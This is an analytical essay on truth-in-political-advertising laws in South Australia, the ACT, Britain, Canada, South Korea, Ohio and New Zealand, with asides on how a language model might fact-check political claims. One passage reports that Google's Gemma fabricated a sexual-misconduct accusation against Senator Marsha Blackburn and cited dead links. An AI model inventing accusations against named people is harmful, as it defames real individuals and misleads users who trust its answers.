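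But a test of accuracy alone would probably have made the Commissioner's job harder. Campaigns round numbers, shorten titles and get dates wrong, and opponents could have reported each slip as a breach. The materiality requirement lets the Commissioner dismiss these complaints, including those meant to tie up a rival, which is why Ng recommends enforcing it. It also helps the law survive a constitutional challenge, because a law that punished trivial mistakes would burden political speech more, for less benefit. These are good reasons to keep the requirement, provided that "material" means that the error is significant, not that it swings an election.

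### True but misleading, and wrong but harmless

The section covers only claims that are both inaccurate and misleading, so it would not cover either of these invented examples. Suppose an opposition party advertises that "ten schools have closed under this government". Ten schools did close, but each merged with another school on the same site, and no child has to travel any further. The claim is accurate but misleading, because most readers will picture empty buildings and longer journeys. Now suppose a leaflet attacks a candidate for voting against hospital funding on 3 June, when the vote took place on 4 June. The date is wrong, but it does not mislead readers about how the candidate voted.

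| Claim | Inaccurate? | Misleading? | Material? | Breach of section 113? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Liberals have stated that schools with fewer than 300 students face closure (*Cameron*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A vote for an independent makes Rann premier, thanks to preferences (*King*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overspending of $5 million, when the figure was $3.8 million | Yes | Slightly | No | No |
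| Ten schools have closed (invented) | No | Yes | Yes | No, if read literally |
| The candidate voted against funding on 3 June (invented) | Yes | No | No | No |

Few people will mind if the wrong date goes unpunished, but the schools claim is more troubling because it shows that a careful advertiser can mislead on purpose without writing a false sentence. Victoria's electoral commissioner told a hearing of the Parliament of Victoria (2009) that courts and senior lawyers interpret misleading-advertising laws "very literally", which favours such advertisers.

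A real complaint in the ACT resembled the schools example. In 2024 Labor advertised that the only time the Liberals had formed government there was with the help of independents. Independents for Canberra, a new party, complained and lost. If Labor had its history right, the sentence was accurate, but a left-leaning voter might well have concluded that voting for an independent now would put the Liberals in power. The Liberals breached the law in 1997 with much the same warning about Rann because they made a claim about how votes work, whereas Labor made a claim about the past and left voters to draw the conclusion.

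Consumer law often goes further. In a 2017 parliamentary record on openparliament.ca, a speaker describing how officials apply Canada's Competition Act said the test was whether a claim is "false or misleading in a material respect", judged by its general impression as well as its literal meaning. Under that test, a business could not rely on the literal truth of its words if the overall impression was false and likely to influence customers.

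Section 113 can sometimes reach the same result through an implied statement, like the one the Commissioner found in the $302 dispute. He could treat "ten schools have closed" the same way if he thought it implied that families had lost their local school. The more literally he reads advertisements, the wider the gap in the law. But if he reads too much into them, the requirement that a statement be inaccurate adds nothing to the requirement that it be misleading, and advertisers become liable for things they never claimed.

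### What a model should report

Section 113 applies only to claims that are both inaccurate and misleading, partly because a breach can lead to a fine. A language model answering a voter's question doesn't impose fines, so it has no reason to require both. It should tell the voter about the school mergers even though the advertisement might be lawful.

A model should report separately whether a claim's words are accurate, what a reader would probably take from them, and how much any error matters. If it gives only one score, it might rate both the schools claim and the $5 million overspending claim "half true". Users couldn't tell from that score that the schools claim leaves out a fact and the overspending claim gives too large a number.

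For the 1993 advertisement, an AI system could answer that Lucas had ruled out closing schools with 300 students, although he accepted that a few very small ones might close. Viewers would probably conclude that hundreds of schools were at risk. The error is serious because the advertisement's whole warning depends on the cut-off that Labor attributed to him. A reader who disagrees that the error is serious can still use the account of what Lucas said.

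Importance is the hardest part to judge. A model cannot know how many votes an advertisement will change, but it can more easily judge whether the advertisement's point would still hold after the correction. The charge of overspending still holds at $3.8 million, while the Liberals' energy promise shrinks to a fraction of its size. This test will not settle every case, since people can disagree about an advertisement's point, but the model can state the point it has assumed.

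Quotations need a stricter procedure. The model should find the original recording, transcript or questionnaire, compare it with the quotation word by word, and explain how each difference affects the meaning. Dropping an "um" changes nothing, but replacing "readily" with "allowed" turned Castley's objection to easy access into support for a ban. If the model can find only a news report that paraphrases her, it should tell the user and not treat the paraphrase as her words. Where an advertiser has paraphrased openly, as Labor did with Lucas, the model also has to compare the meaning and look for any qualification the advertiser left out.

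A model needs a materiality threshold for its own criticisms, even though it imposes no penalties. If it listed five trivial slips in one party's leaflet and left users to decide which ones matter, the party would look dishonest even if its main claim were sound. The answer would mislead users although every item on the list was accurate. The model can mention that the hospital vote took place on 4 June, but it should first tell the user that the candidate did vote against the funding.

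## Attacks on a candidate's character, and what the speaker knew

Unlike section 113, Britain's section 106 and Canada's section 91 apply only to certain claims about individuals, and both depend partly on what the speaker believed. These limits allow rough argument during campaigns. They also mean that a politician can lie to voters, and be proven to have lied, without breaking election law, as happened in Scotland in 2015.

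### Personal or political

In *R (Woolas) v The Parliamentary Election Court* (2010), the English High Court gave the leading account of why section 106 covers only statements about a candidate's personal character and conduct. The judges thought that Parliament, in 1895, had expected candidates to make unfounded allegations about each other's politics and had trusted voters to discount them. Voters are less able to recognise a false story about someone's private life, and the victim would struggle to get help from the ordinary courts during a campaign.

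Some of the early distinctions look odd today. During the Boer War, opponents of the sitting MP in Cockermouth told voters that he did nothing but take the enemy's side. This was a serious charge in 1900, but the law did not cover it because it concerned his politics. Yet in 1896 Baron Pollock thought the law would cover a false report that a temperance supporter had drunk a glass of sherry. On his view, the law could cover a statement that accused no one of wrongdoing, as long as it was about the candidate personally and could lose the candidate votes.

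The *North Louth* petition of 1911 made it harder to separate attacks on a candidate's personal conduct from attacks on his political conduct. An Irish election court found that a candidate had been falsely accused of getting government jobs for his relatives. His party's members had pledged to seek no such favours, so the charge was plainly political, but the judges held that it was also about his personal conduct. Justice Gibson wrote that a politician must put up with attacks on his public conduct, but that "the man beneath the politician" deserved protection when someone falsely attacked his honour. He suggested that a leaflet misreporting a candidate's votes on old-age pensions might damage the candidate's honour more than his political character. If that were right, section 106 would cover many ordinary campaign falsehoods.

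### The Woolas leaflets

Nearly a century passed before an election court again unseated an MP on this ground. In May 2010 Phil Woolas, Labour's immigration minister, held Oldham East and Saddleworth by 103 votes. Elwyn Watkins, the Liberal Democrat who came second, complained about five statements in Labour's leaflets. Two judges sitting as an election court upheld three of the complaints, and the High Court then reviewed their reading of the law.

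| What the leaflets claimed about Watkins | Election court | High Court |
|---|---|---|
| He had broken a promise to live in the constituency | False and personal | Political, so outside section 106 |
| He had sought the votes of Muslims who advocated violence, in particular against Woolas | False and personal | Personal |
| He had refused to condemn extremists who advocated violence against Woolas | False and personal | Personal |
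| Someone had estimated the cost of his campaign at over £200,000 | True | Not reviewed |
| He had broken the law on election spending, with money from Sheikh Abdullah, his employer | Untrue, but Woolas might have had reasonable grounds to believe it | Not reviewed |

The courts disagreed about the first claim. The election court reasoned that Watkins could control where he lived, so breaking this promise would show that he was untrustworthy, whereas changed circumstances can excuse other broken promises. The High Court thought this reasoning would draw judges into politics. They might have to decide, for example, whether an MP who broke a pledge on housing because the party ordered it could have kept the pledge. In the High Court's view, where a candidate lives and whether he kept his word about it were both part of his political position.

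On the second claim, the High Court reasoned that saying Watkins was wooing "extremists" would have been political hyperbole about the support he wanted. But the leaflet put the words beneath a photograph of demonstrators, one with a placard calling for beheadings, and the election court had found that readers would take "extremists" to mean people who advocated violence. The claim was therefore about Watkins's personal character, because it implied that he was willing to condone threats of violence for political gain. The third claim was personal for the same reason.

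Two of the complaints against Woolas failed. According to *Parliamentary election petitions* (White, 2015), the judges accepted the £200,000 claim as true because an estimate had been made, apparently by a member of Woolas's own team, although it was unclear how. This very literal reading would allow a party to guess a damaging number and then truthfully report that an estimate exists. The spending accusation was untrue, and it was more serious because it alleged a crime. The complaint about it failed only because the judges were not sure that Woolas lacked reasonable grounds for the accusation.

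In response to *North Louth*, the High Court held that a statement is either personal or political and "cannot be both". The penalty was a major reason. Once an election court reports that a winning candidate is personally guilty, the election is annulled and the candidate is banned from office for three years, and the court cannot reduce either penalty. Judges therefore have to protect free speech when they decide what the offence covers. Since section 106 also applies to careless statements, reading it broadly would have punished honest but careless mistakes about an opponent's politics.

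Woolas still lost his seat, because two findings remained and the penalty followed automatically. Watkins did not have to prove that the leaflets had changed the result. (Woolas strongly disputed the finding of dishonesty, but the review could not reopen the facts.)

The cases are less clear-cut than "cannot be both" suggests. The High Court accepted that an accusation of corruption in public office is personal, even though it is about how someone did a political job. In practice the judges seem to have asked whether the claim would still disgrace the candidate if voters ignored the politics. An accusation of condoning violence or taking bribes would, but an accusation of failing to move house would not. Under this test, section 106 would probably not have covered the misquotation of Leanne Castley in Canberra, because it misstated her position on abortion law.

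### Calling an opponent a racist

Five years later, a case in east London concerned a much more common insult. Lutfur Rahman had won re-election as mayor of Tower Hamlets in 2014, defeating his main opponent, Labour's John Biggs. Voters challenged the result, alleging that Rahman's campaign had falsely portrayed Biggs as a racist and had committed various kinds of electoral fraud. Richard Mawrey, who heard the petition in the High Court, had no doubt in *Erlam & Ors v Rahman & Anor* (2015) that calling a man a racist is a statement of fact about his personal character. He found Rahman guilty under section 106 and of other offences, and annulled the election.

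The campaign's main evidence was a BBC interview from September 2013. In it, Biggs said that all of Rahman's councillors were Bangladeshi and that his policies focused primarily on that community. Biggs added that the community was very important but not the only one in the borough. Five months later Rahman's colleague Alibor Choudhury complained to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public regulator. He quoted only Biggs's first sentence, and issued a press release the next day. Mawrey thought Biggs's remark was true and not racist.

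This is hard to reconcile with *Hanna v Sibbons*, in which Labor could call Kris Hanna "soft on crime" because it printed the speeches on which it based the label. Rahman's lawyer argued similarly that the campaign had only criticised "racially insensitive remarks". Mawrey began with a dictionary definition of racism as a belief, and whether someone holds a belief is a question of fact. But voters can only infer a belief from what a person says and does, and the South Australian court called an inference from quoted words opinion. In South Australia, a leaflet that printed the whole interview and called it racist would have had a reasonable defence.

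Mawrey treated most of the sniping in 2013 as normal local politics. He also noted that section 106 does not cover false statements about a party, so it did not apply to the accusation that Labour was "institutionally racist".

### Candidates who lie about themselves

Mawrey also remarked that the wording of section 106 could cover false praise, such as a claim that a candidate had won a medal for bravery. Within months, a Scottish election court had to decide whether it covered a false denial. Alistair Carmichael, the Liberal Democrat Secretary of State for Scotland, had authorised the leak of a memo suggesting that Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, privately wanted the Conservative David Cameron to remain prime minister. When Channel 4 News asked him about it during the 2015 campaign, he said he had first heard of the memo from a journalist. After he kept his seat and admitted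 the truth, four constituents petitioned to remove him.

The judges ruled that section 106 can apply to what candidates say about themselves. Democratic Audit's *The Carmichael case shows that we need a stronger public understanding* (2016) reports that they called Carmichael's answer a "blatant lie" and accepted that he told it partly to avoid looking less attractive to voters. He won because they were not satisfied that the lie was about his personal character or conduct. He had denied knowing about a leak but made no claim about what sort of man he was. Lib Dem Voice's *Carmichael election stands, petition refused* quotes the judges as saying that the petition would have failed even on the balance of probabilities.

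Democratic Audit thinks Carmichael would probably have lost if he had added that he was a man of integrity who would never authorise such a leak. The University of Aberdeen's *How election courts work* (2015) draws the same contrast. This is a strange place to put the boundary, because voters who heard the bare denial would have reached the same conclusion about his honesty. The boast would have added little to that conclusion, but it would have increased his legal risk. The section also refers to "conduct", and his authorising the leak was conduct. The decision makes more sense as an application of *Woolas*, because a minister's handling of a government memo is political conduct.

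South Korean law goes further and bans candidates from making false statements about their own acts. Prosecutors used it against Lee Jae-myung, who narrowly lost the 2022 presidential election, over two sets of remarks from 2021. One concerned Kim Moon-ki, an official involved in a property scandal from Lee's time as mayor of Seongnam. Lee said his opponents had cropped a group photograph to make it look as if he had played golf with Kim. In the other, Lee claimed that the land ministry had threatened city officials to get a site rezoned.

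| Court | The golf remark | The rezoning remark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Central District Court, November 2024 | A false denial of having golfed with Kim | A false statement of fact | One year in prison, suspended |
| Seoul High Court, March 2025 | A comment on the photograph, not a denial | Opinion or exaggeration | Acquittal |
| Supreme Court, May 2025 | A false denial, as voters would understand it | A false statement of fact | Acquittal overturned by 10 votes to 2, case sent back |

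These reversals came from disagreement about what Lee's sentences meant, not from new evidence about golf. The High Court kept closer to his words, while the Supreme Court kept closer to the impression they left. Lee won the presidency in June 2025, and later that month the High Court postponed his retrial indefinitely, citing the constitution's protection of a sitting president from prosecution.

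Wales has considered dropping the restriction to personal character. A bill that the Welsh government introduced in November 2025 provided for a ban on false or misleading statements of fact made to affect the result of an election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Such a ban could cover a lie like Carmichael's. But the bill as introduced left the details of the offence to later legislation, including what a speaker must have known to be guilty of it.

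### What the speaker believed

Section 113 imposes strict liability, but two of the judges in *Cameron v Becker*, the case about school closures, said in passing that an advertiser could still rely on honest and reasonable mistake of fact, a general defence in Australian criminal law. Labor's state secretary had argued that he sincerely took the Liberal spokesman to mean that any school with fewer than 300 students might close. His argument failed because no reasonable person could have understood the interview that way.

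Under section 106, courts ask much the same two questions: whether the speaker believed the statement, and whether there were reasonable grounds for it. Someone who sincerely repeats a baseless rumour about a rival's private life therefore commits an offence. The High Court in *Woolas* acknowledged that people often form beliefs about candidates without good reason, but saw no objection to requiring people to take care before attacking someone's character.

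In 2019, Canada's Parliament tried to remove the question of what the speaker knew by deleting the word "knowingly" from section 91 of the country's election law. The section prohibits false claims that a candidate, or a public figure associated with a party, has broken the law, faces a charge or is under investigation, according to Law Times' *Court hears constitutional challenge to election law prohibiting certain false statements*. The maximum penalties, according to Lawfare, included five years in prison. Also in 2019, a Conservative communications director tweeted that Justin Trudeau was under police investigation. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Can the Government Prohibit the Spread of Falsehoods in an Election* (2021) calls this claim completely untrue.

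Law Times' *Superior Court rules federal election misinformation law unconstitutional* reported that an Ontario judge, Breese Davies, struck the provision down in February 2021 as an unjustified limit on free expression. The section still required an intention to influence the election, but openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #53 for Finance in the 43rd Parliament, 2nd Session* records an official telling Parliament's finance committee that the court had treated knowledge of falsity as a separate matter. The distinction is sound, because nearly everyone who posts about a candidate in a campaign hopes to influence votes, including people who believe what they post. The US Supreme Court had likewise refused, in *United States v Alvarez* (2012), to treat falsity alone as enough to remove protection from speech. Parliament restored the knowledge requirement in June 2021.

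Suppose a campaigner publishes an advertisement saying that a rival is under police investigation for fraud, when there is no investigation. The ruling would depend heavily on the standard applied.

| Why the campaigner said it | Section 113 | Section 106 | Section 91 since June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A police spokesman confirmed it by mistake | Probably a defence in court, though the Commissioner could still ask for a retraction | No offence | No offence |
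| An anonymous message said so, and the campaigner believed it | Offence | Offence | No offence |
| The campaigner made it up | Offence | Offence | Offence |

The middle row matters most, because a good deal of false campaign material probably starts with someone who wanted to believe a rumour. Canada's standard protects that person and gives the rival no remedy under section 91. It also rewards campaigners for not checking, because a phone call to the police might give them the knowledge that would make publication a crime. Section 106 gives them a better incentive to check. But prison is a heavy penalty for carelessness, which makes Canada's standard easier to defend. A request to withdraw an advertisement punishes nobody, so it can reasonably depend on whether the claim is wrong, whatever the campaigner believed.

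### "False" and "lie" need different evidence

A language model is in a similar position to a commissioner asking for a withdrawal. It can often report that a claim does not match a record. To call the claim a lie, it also needs evidence of what the speaker believed when making it.

That evidence was unusually good against Carmichael. His adviser had described the memo to him on a flight to the Faroe Islands in March 2015, and he had approved its release. But a model checking his Channel 4 interview on the night of the broadcast would have had none of this evidence. It could have reported only that he denied any knowledge and that nobody had established who leaked the memo. Once he had confessed and two judges had called his answer a lie, a model could call it a lie and attribute that finding to the judges.

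Woolas's claim about the broken promise is a harder example. In its summary, which White reproduces, the election court said he did not believe the claim, which sounds like a finding that he lied. The High Court read the same decision as a finding of carelessness. Woolas accepted that by the time the leaflet went out he did not believe Watkins lived elsewhere. But he said the leaflet meant that Watkins had failed to keep his word between April 2007 and February 2010. If he meant that, he may have been careless about how readers would take it without intending to deceive them. A model that finds a statement false on its most natural reading has not yet shown that the speaker meant it that way.

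Dates can help show what a speaker knew. In the Tower Hamlets case, a solicitor at the equality regulator told Choudhury in a letter that he was "rightly concerned" about Biggs's remarks. On 11 April 2014 the regulator's chief legal officer retracted that letter, and four days later Rahman's side issued another press release about Biggs. Relying on the solicitor's letter might have been reasonable until the campaign learned of the retraction, but not afterwards. A model can set out such a sequence and let the user judge. It should also check whether an official letter has been retracted before citing it.

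Some ordinary verbs also imply that a person knew something. The Oldham judges noticed this in the charge that Watkins was "refusing" to condemn threats, because nobody can refuse to condemn something they have not heard of. "Ignored", "concealed" and "covered up" also imply knowledge. A model summarising a news story could easily write that a senator "refused to comment" when the reporter wrote only that she had not replied. The summary would then imply that she knew about the request and chose not to answer, which the reporter had not claimed.

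This caution favours politicians who lie skilfully. They leave little evidence of what they knew, so a model that requires a confession before it alleges lying will mostly call them mistaken. The model can reduce this problem by reporting the evidence it does have, such as three earlier corrections that the politician acknowledged. Users can then easily conclude that the politician knew the claim was false, without the model claiming to know it.

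### Accusations that a model invents

Models also generate false accusations. In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican US senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models that Google offers to developers. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma had responded with a story about a state trooper and non-consensual acts during her 1987 campaign for the state senate. Blackburn wrote that there had been no such accusation and no such trooper, and that her campaign was in 1998. The links Gemma supplied as evidence led to error pages or unrelated articles. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never intended consumers to use the model for factual questions.

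If a rival had printed that story in a British election leaflet, section 106 would clearly have applied. Sexual conduct is among the High Court's examples of personal matters, and voters could not have judged the story from what they knew of her politics. But the tests of fault were written for people. It is not much use asking whether Gemma honestly believed the story, and Google presumably did not know the model would produce it.

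The tests do apply to a person who repeats the story. A campaigner who trusted the answer and put it in an advertisement would commit no offence under a law like Canada's, because she did not know it was false. Under section 106 she would have to show reasonable grounds for believing it, and a chatbot's answer with dead links is unlikely to be enough. Under section 113 the claim would be inaccurate and misleading regardless of where she found it, and her only defence would be that the mistake was reasonable.

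A model needs a stricter rule for accusations against named people than for claims about budgets or bus routes. It should not state that someone committed a crime, or was accused of one, unless it has opened a source that says so and confirmed that the source is about the same person. It should also distinguish between an allegation, a charge and a conviction, because a reader who sees only the word "fraud" may assume the person was convicted. If it finds nothing, it should say that it found no record of such an accusation. That answer would have been accurate about Blackburn, and it does not require the model to vouch for anyone's character.

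## Complaints: who files them, who must prove them and how they end

ECSA does not have the staff to monitor political advertising, so it applies section 113 only when somebody complains. Mick Sherry, the Commissioner, told Ng that the main complainants are the major parties, which watch each other's material closely. Members of the public complain too, but they often misunderstand what ECSA can do. Council elections, which are covered by a parallel law, cause further problems because they involve more than 1,000 individual candidates, many of whom know little about the rules.

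### The South Australian record

The table combines Ng's compilation of complaints about misleading advertising with ECSA's own reports on the 2018 and 2022 elections.

| State election | Complaints | What ECSA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 40 | Requested 6 retractions or withdrawals |
| 2002 | 53 | Pursued none, but warned parties about borderline material |
| 2006 | 32 | No figures |
| 2010 | 63 | Requested 2 retractions or withdrawals, issued 2 warnings |
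| 2014 | 90 or 35 | Made 11 requests to stop publication |
| 2018 | 38 | Requested 7 retractions, 9 halts to publication and 1 other remedy; issued 3 warnings |
| 2022 | 117 | Requested 9 retractions, 11 halts to publication and 2 other remedies; issued 2 warnings |

In 2022, misleading advertising made up 117 of the 218 alleged breaches of the Electoral Act that ECSA handled. The Commissioner found no breach in 83 of the 117 and had too little evidence to assess another 10. The remaining 24, about one in five, led to a request or a warning, and ECSA referred none of them for prosecution.

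The 2022 total is sometimes given as 122 instead of 117. ECSA reported 122 such complaints to a federal parliamentary committee that November, and its *Candidate Briefing Session (Townhall)* (2026) attributes 55% of 222 alleged breaches to misleading advertising, which comes to the same number. The difference is small, and only the figure of 117 comes with a breakdown of outcomes.

ECSA's 2018 figures list 43 outcomes for 38 complaints, so some complaints must have had more than one, such as a retraction and a halt to publication. The Commissioner found no breach in nine complaints and could not properly assess 14. If those two groups do not overlap, the other 15 led to some action.

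On that reading, the number of complaints tripled between 2018 and 2022, while the number that succeeded rose only from 15 to 24. Findings of no breach rose from nine to 83, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in complaints. Among complaints that ECSA could assess, the success rate fell from about 63% to 22%.

Sherry told Ng that complaints "have skyrocketed" because campaigns now have Facebook pages and posts as well as flyers in letterboxes. That explains why there was more to complain about, but not why so many more of the complaints failed. Parties may have filed weaker complaints on purpose, or people may have reported posts that annoyed them without knowing what the law covers.

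Complaints clearly jumped in 2022, but the earlier figures are too uneven to show the general upward trend Ng describes. Complaints fell between 2002 and 2006, and the 2014 figure is uncertain because it is 90 in Ng's table but 35 in the accompanying text. ECSA also changed its counting method after 2014, and in 2018 it counted allegations made against each section of the Act.

ECSA prepared for a large number of complaints at the March 2026 election. The Point reported that month that earlier commissioners had estimated they spent almost all their time deciding whether advertisements broke the law, and that the current commissioner planned to double the number of staff investigating claims. ECSA also told candidates in January that it would not investigate complaints that lacked substance or merit.

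### One success in 32

The Australian Capital Territory's first election under its copy of section 113 drew fewer complaints, and a much smaller share succeeded. According to the ACT Electoral Commission's *Report on the ACT Legislative Assembly Election 2024*, the territory's commissioner, Damian Cantwell, received 32 complaints and upheld one, about the altered quotation from Leanne Castley. Most of the other 31 failed because the advertisement contained no statement of fact. In a small number, Cantwell found a statement of fact but decided it was not inaccurate and misleading.

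Ng reported only three complaints because the research relied on interviews with party figures soon after the vote. The Liberals recalled making one complaint and Independents for Canberra two, while Labor and the Greens recalled making none. If they remembered correctly, as many as 29 of the 32 complaints came from others, perhaps voters, smaller parties or individual candidates. Labor recalled being the target of only three, so the commission may have dismissed many of the rest without contacting the advertiser.

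This would make the ACT quite different from South Australia, where the major parties file most of the complaints. It might also explain the low success rate, since voters may not know, as party lawyers do, that section 113 excludes opinions. The published figures cannot confirm this because they do not identify the complainants. The Australia Institute's *2024 ACT election* (2025) recommends that the commission release more information about complaints and publish its reasons when it finds advertising misleading.

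Even 32 complaints were expensive to handle. The commission received A$301,000 to hire two temporary staff for the work, which comes to about A$9,400 per complaint if it spent the whole sum. It also borrowed a manager from ECSA.

Both commissions have had to decide what counts as an advertisement, because neither law has a usable definition. Cantwell relied on the Macquarie Dictionary, which defines it as a public announcement designed to attract attention. He thought it unclear whether that covered social media posts or published recordings of live interviews. In South Australia, some advertisers have answered complaints by citing whichever dictionary suits them. A complaint can therefore fail before anyone considers whether the claim is true.

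### Who has to prove what

A complaint under section 113 fails unless the complainant proves that the advertisement broke the law. ECSA told candidates before the 2026 election that "proof must be provided" and that it would not conduct research or gather further evidence.

A complaint goes through several steps:

1. The complainant lodges it in writing, identifying the statement and supplying evidence that it is inaccurate and misleading.
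2. ECSA asks for anything missing. In 2018 it closed several files unresolved because complainants never supplied enough.
3. ECSA invites the advertiser to respond, and often has to go back to the complainant about the response. On polling day, the advertiser may get only two hours.
4. Government lawyers advise on whether there has been a breach. According to Ng, they also do some extra investigative work, so ECSA's refusal to investigate is not quite absolute.
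5. The Commissioner decides on the balance of probabilities, which means asking whether a breach is more likely than not.

A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence leaves the Commissioner about 70% sure that an advertisement broke the law, the Commissioner can request a retraction, but a court that was only 70% sure would have to acquit. The lack of prosecutions in 2018 and 2022 therefore does not mean the Commissioner's findings were mistaken. Commissioners have also differed in how willing they are to go to court.

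The burden of proof is easy to meet when the evidence is public, but much harder when only the advertiser has it. Anyone who complained about the Liberals' $302 energy saving could point to the modelling that the party had cited. But suppose a party advertises that 80% of nurses in its own survey want to quit. A rival who suspects that the survey never took place cannot prove it, and ECSA will not look for evidence itself. In practice, the Commissioner seems to relax the rule for alleged secret plans, such as the health cuts in Peter Malinauskas's retracted post.

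The ACT's commissioner can do more to help complainants. He can investigate to corroborate the evidence, and in the Castley case his staff found the original statement and looked for supporting documents, according to the ACT Electoral Commission's *Answer to question taken on notice* (2025). This is fairer to complainants without lawyers, but it takes time. The commission needed 16 days to reach a decision on a single quotation.

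In New Zealand, the advertiser bears the burden of proof. The Advertising Standards Authority treats party advertisements as advocacy, and its code requires them to identify the advertiser, distinguish opinion clearly from fact, and make no factual claim that the advertiser cannot substantiate. The party with the nurses' survey would have to produce it. This rule suits the Authority because it can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot fine or imprison anyone, whereas a criminal court applying a similar rule would convict people because they had lost their records.

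It is less clear how much this changes campaigns. Ng quotes an Australia Institute paper that credits the system with "significant analysis and the real threat of withdrawal". But Alan Renwick and Michela Palese, whom Ng also cites, considered the authority's role marginal. They thought the same of the separate regulator for broadcast advertisements, which had not ruled against any in more than 20 years.

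Ohio's system required more proof than South Australia's, but it let complainants win an early finding of probable cause. The US Supreme Court described the procedure in *Susan B. Anthony List v Driehaus* (2014), in which a campaign group sought to challenge the state's law. Anyone with personal knowledge of a false campaign statement could complain to the Ohio Elections Commission. When an election was near, a panel of at least three commissioners had to meet, generally within two business days, to decide whether there was probable cause to believe the complaint. If there was, the complaint went to the full commission. The commission could find a violation only on "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The complainant also had to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether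 it was. If the commission found a violation, it had to refer the case to a prosecutor.

The group's lawyers told the court that the commission handled between 20 and 80 complaints about false statements a year, and the state did not dispute this. That is few for a state with more than six times South Australia's population. But a complainant could announce a finding of probable cause in the last weeks of a campaign, long before anyone had proved the complaint.

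### Tactical complaints

Tactical complaints are filed to distract or embarrass an opponent, whatever their merits. Ohio's attorney general told the Supreme Court that the state's system invited them. He argued that complainants could time their filings to cause the most disruption, knowing that the final decision would probably come after the election.

The evidence from South Australia on the tactical use of complaints is mixed. After a by-election in 2009, ECSA wrote that complaints under section 113 had "appeared to degenerate" into a tit-for-tat distraction. But David Gully, a former deputy commissioner, told Ng that he saw no sign of tactical use up to the 2010 election. Academic supporters of the law wrote in 2022 that there was still no evidence of such use, although their account of how the law had been used stopped in 2021.

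Ng concluded from the 34 interviews for the McKinnon report that South Australian parties had used complaints as a weapon in 2018 and 2022. Sam Hooper, a lawyer and Liberal volunteer who had helped draft complaints, described both sides filing several at once to "bog the other side down". A former party official called the law "a tool in the toolkit to be exploited". People rarely invent stories that make their own side look cynical, so these accounts deserve some weight. But they don't show how many complaints were tactical, or whether the tactical ones were weaker than the rest.

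Mike Rann, the Labor premier from 2002 to 2011, was less worried. He said that people may complain when they think someone has deliberately and unfairly misrepresented them, according to McKinnon's *Truth in Political Advertising report Interview Summaries* (2024). But he left office well before the elections that worried Ng's other interviewees. His successor, Jay Weatherill, who fought the 2018 campaign as premier, has warned that tactical complaints can "tie up" opponents, according to the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election and Electoral Act* (2026). Weatherill has direct experience of campaigning under the law, but he now works for McKinnon, the foundation that commissioned Ng's research, so his warning is not independent of Ng's findings.

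Ng found no tactical use of complaints in the ACT, but parties there had made very few and had been through only one election under the law. In South Australia, signs of tactical use became clear only after three decades. Parties in the ACT could learn the tactic faster because they have South Australia's example.

The reward for a complaint is usually publicity. Gully said that when the Commissioner upholds a complaint, the winning side holds up the letter on television that night and says the other side has "told fibs". During a November 2024 by-election in the Adelaide seat of Black, the Commissioner ruled against a Liberal claim that state fees and charges had risen by 30% under Labor. The Premier of South Australia (2024) announced in a press release that the Commissioner had found that the Liberals "lied". But section 113 imposes strict liability, so a breach does not show that anyone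 lied.

Labor's complaint in Black may have been entirely sincere. Even a tactical complaint can be correct, and a party can exploit a ruling that it deserved to win. Three days before the 2018 election, Sherry found against Labor, the Liberals and SA Best, a new party, as InDaily reported. He thought all three had published something they should not have, whatever their rivals' motives.

The risk of losing should discourage the weakest complaints. Reggie Martin, a former state secretary of South Australian Labor, has observed that a failed complaint can undermine a party's own case, and Hooper pointed out that the other side can advertise its victory. But the complainant may lose nothing if the decision comes after the vote, or if the aim was only to keep the other side's lawyers busy for a day. Ng recommends firmer deadlines and enforcing the materiality threshold. Requiring complainants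 to supply proof also helps, because it makes frivolous complaints more work. But it makes honest complaints more work too, and parties can afford lawyers more easily than voters can.

### Why the success rate is a poor measure of honesty

Complainants choose what to complain about, so the advertisements challenged in 2022 are not a fair sample of political claims. A defender of the parties might say that about 80% of those advertisements were fine, and a critic might say that one in five was misleading, but neither could use the figure to judge politicians in general.

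Suppose a campaign contains 1,000 factual claims, 50 of them materially false. If rivals are cautious, they might challenge 25 claims, 20 of them false, and 80% of their complaints would succeed. If they challenge every claim they dislike, they might file 100 complaints that include only the same 20 false claims, and 20% would succeed. The success rate differs only because the rivals chose their complaints differently. In both cases, 5% of the campaign's claims are false and 30 false claims go unchallenged.

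Some falsehoods never reach a commissioner because there is nobody to complain about. Ash van Dijk, the ACT Labor secretary, described anonymous letters in 2024 telling a whole suburb that the government would knock down its houses and build apartments. His party could do nothing about them. A count of complaints would miss such material, which may well be worse than anything a party would sign.

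The failed complaints are also a mixture, and only some of them failed because the claim was right.

| Why the complaint failed | What this tells a voter about the claim |
|---|---|
| The material was not an electoral advertisement | Nothing |
| The statement was an opinion or a prediction | It was not a claim that the law could test |
| The complainant supplied too little evidence | It may be true or false |
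| The error was trivial | It was wrong, but not in a way that matters |
| The statement was accurate | It was true |

In the ACT, most of the 31 failed complaints were in the second row, so the commission had confirmed very few of the advertisements as accurate, even though it had upheld only one complaint. A party that says the commissioner "cleared" its advertisement may be presenting a ruling about opinion as a finding that the advertisement was true.

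Cantwell tried to keep these questions apart when he gave evidence in November 2025. He said the law "does not speak to true or false" and that he did not regard himself as "the arbiter of truth" (the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Proof Transcript of Evidence* (2025)). He is right about the complaints he dismissed, because a commissioner can dismiss a complaint without declaring the claim true. He is less convincing about the one he upheld, because the offence requires a statement to be inaccurate as well as misleading, so he had to decide that the claim was wrong. Two weeks after he gave evidence, his own commission wrote that deciding factual accuracy had been "central to the process".

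### Questions put to a model

People also select the political claims they ask a language model about. They may ask because a claim surprised them, because a friend denied it, or because they dislike the politician who made it. A model that took each question as a hint that something was wrong would doubt many accurate claims. If users asked about the same 100 claims as the aggressive complainants in the example, 80 of those claims would be true.

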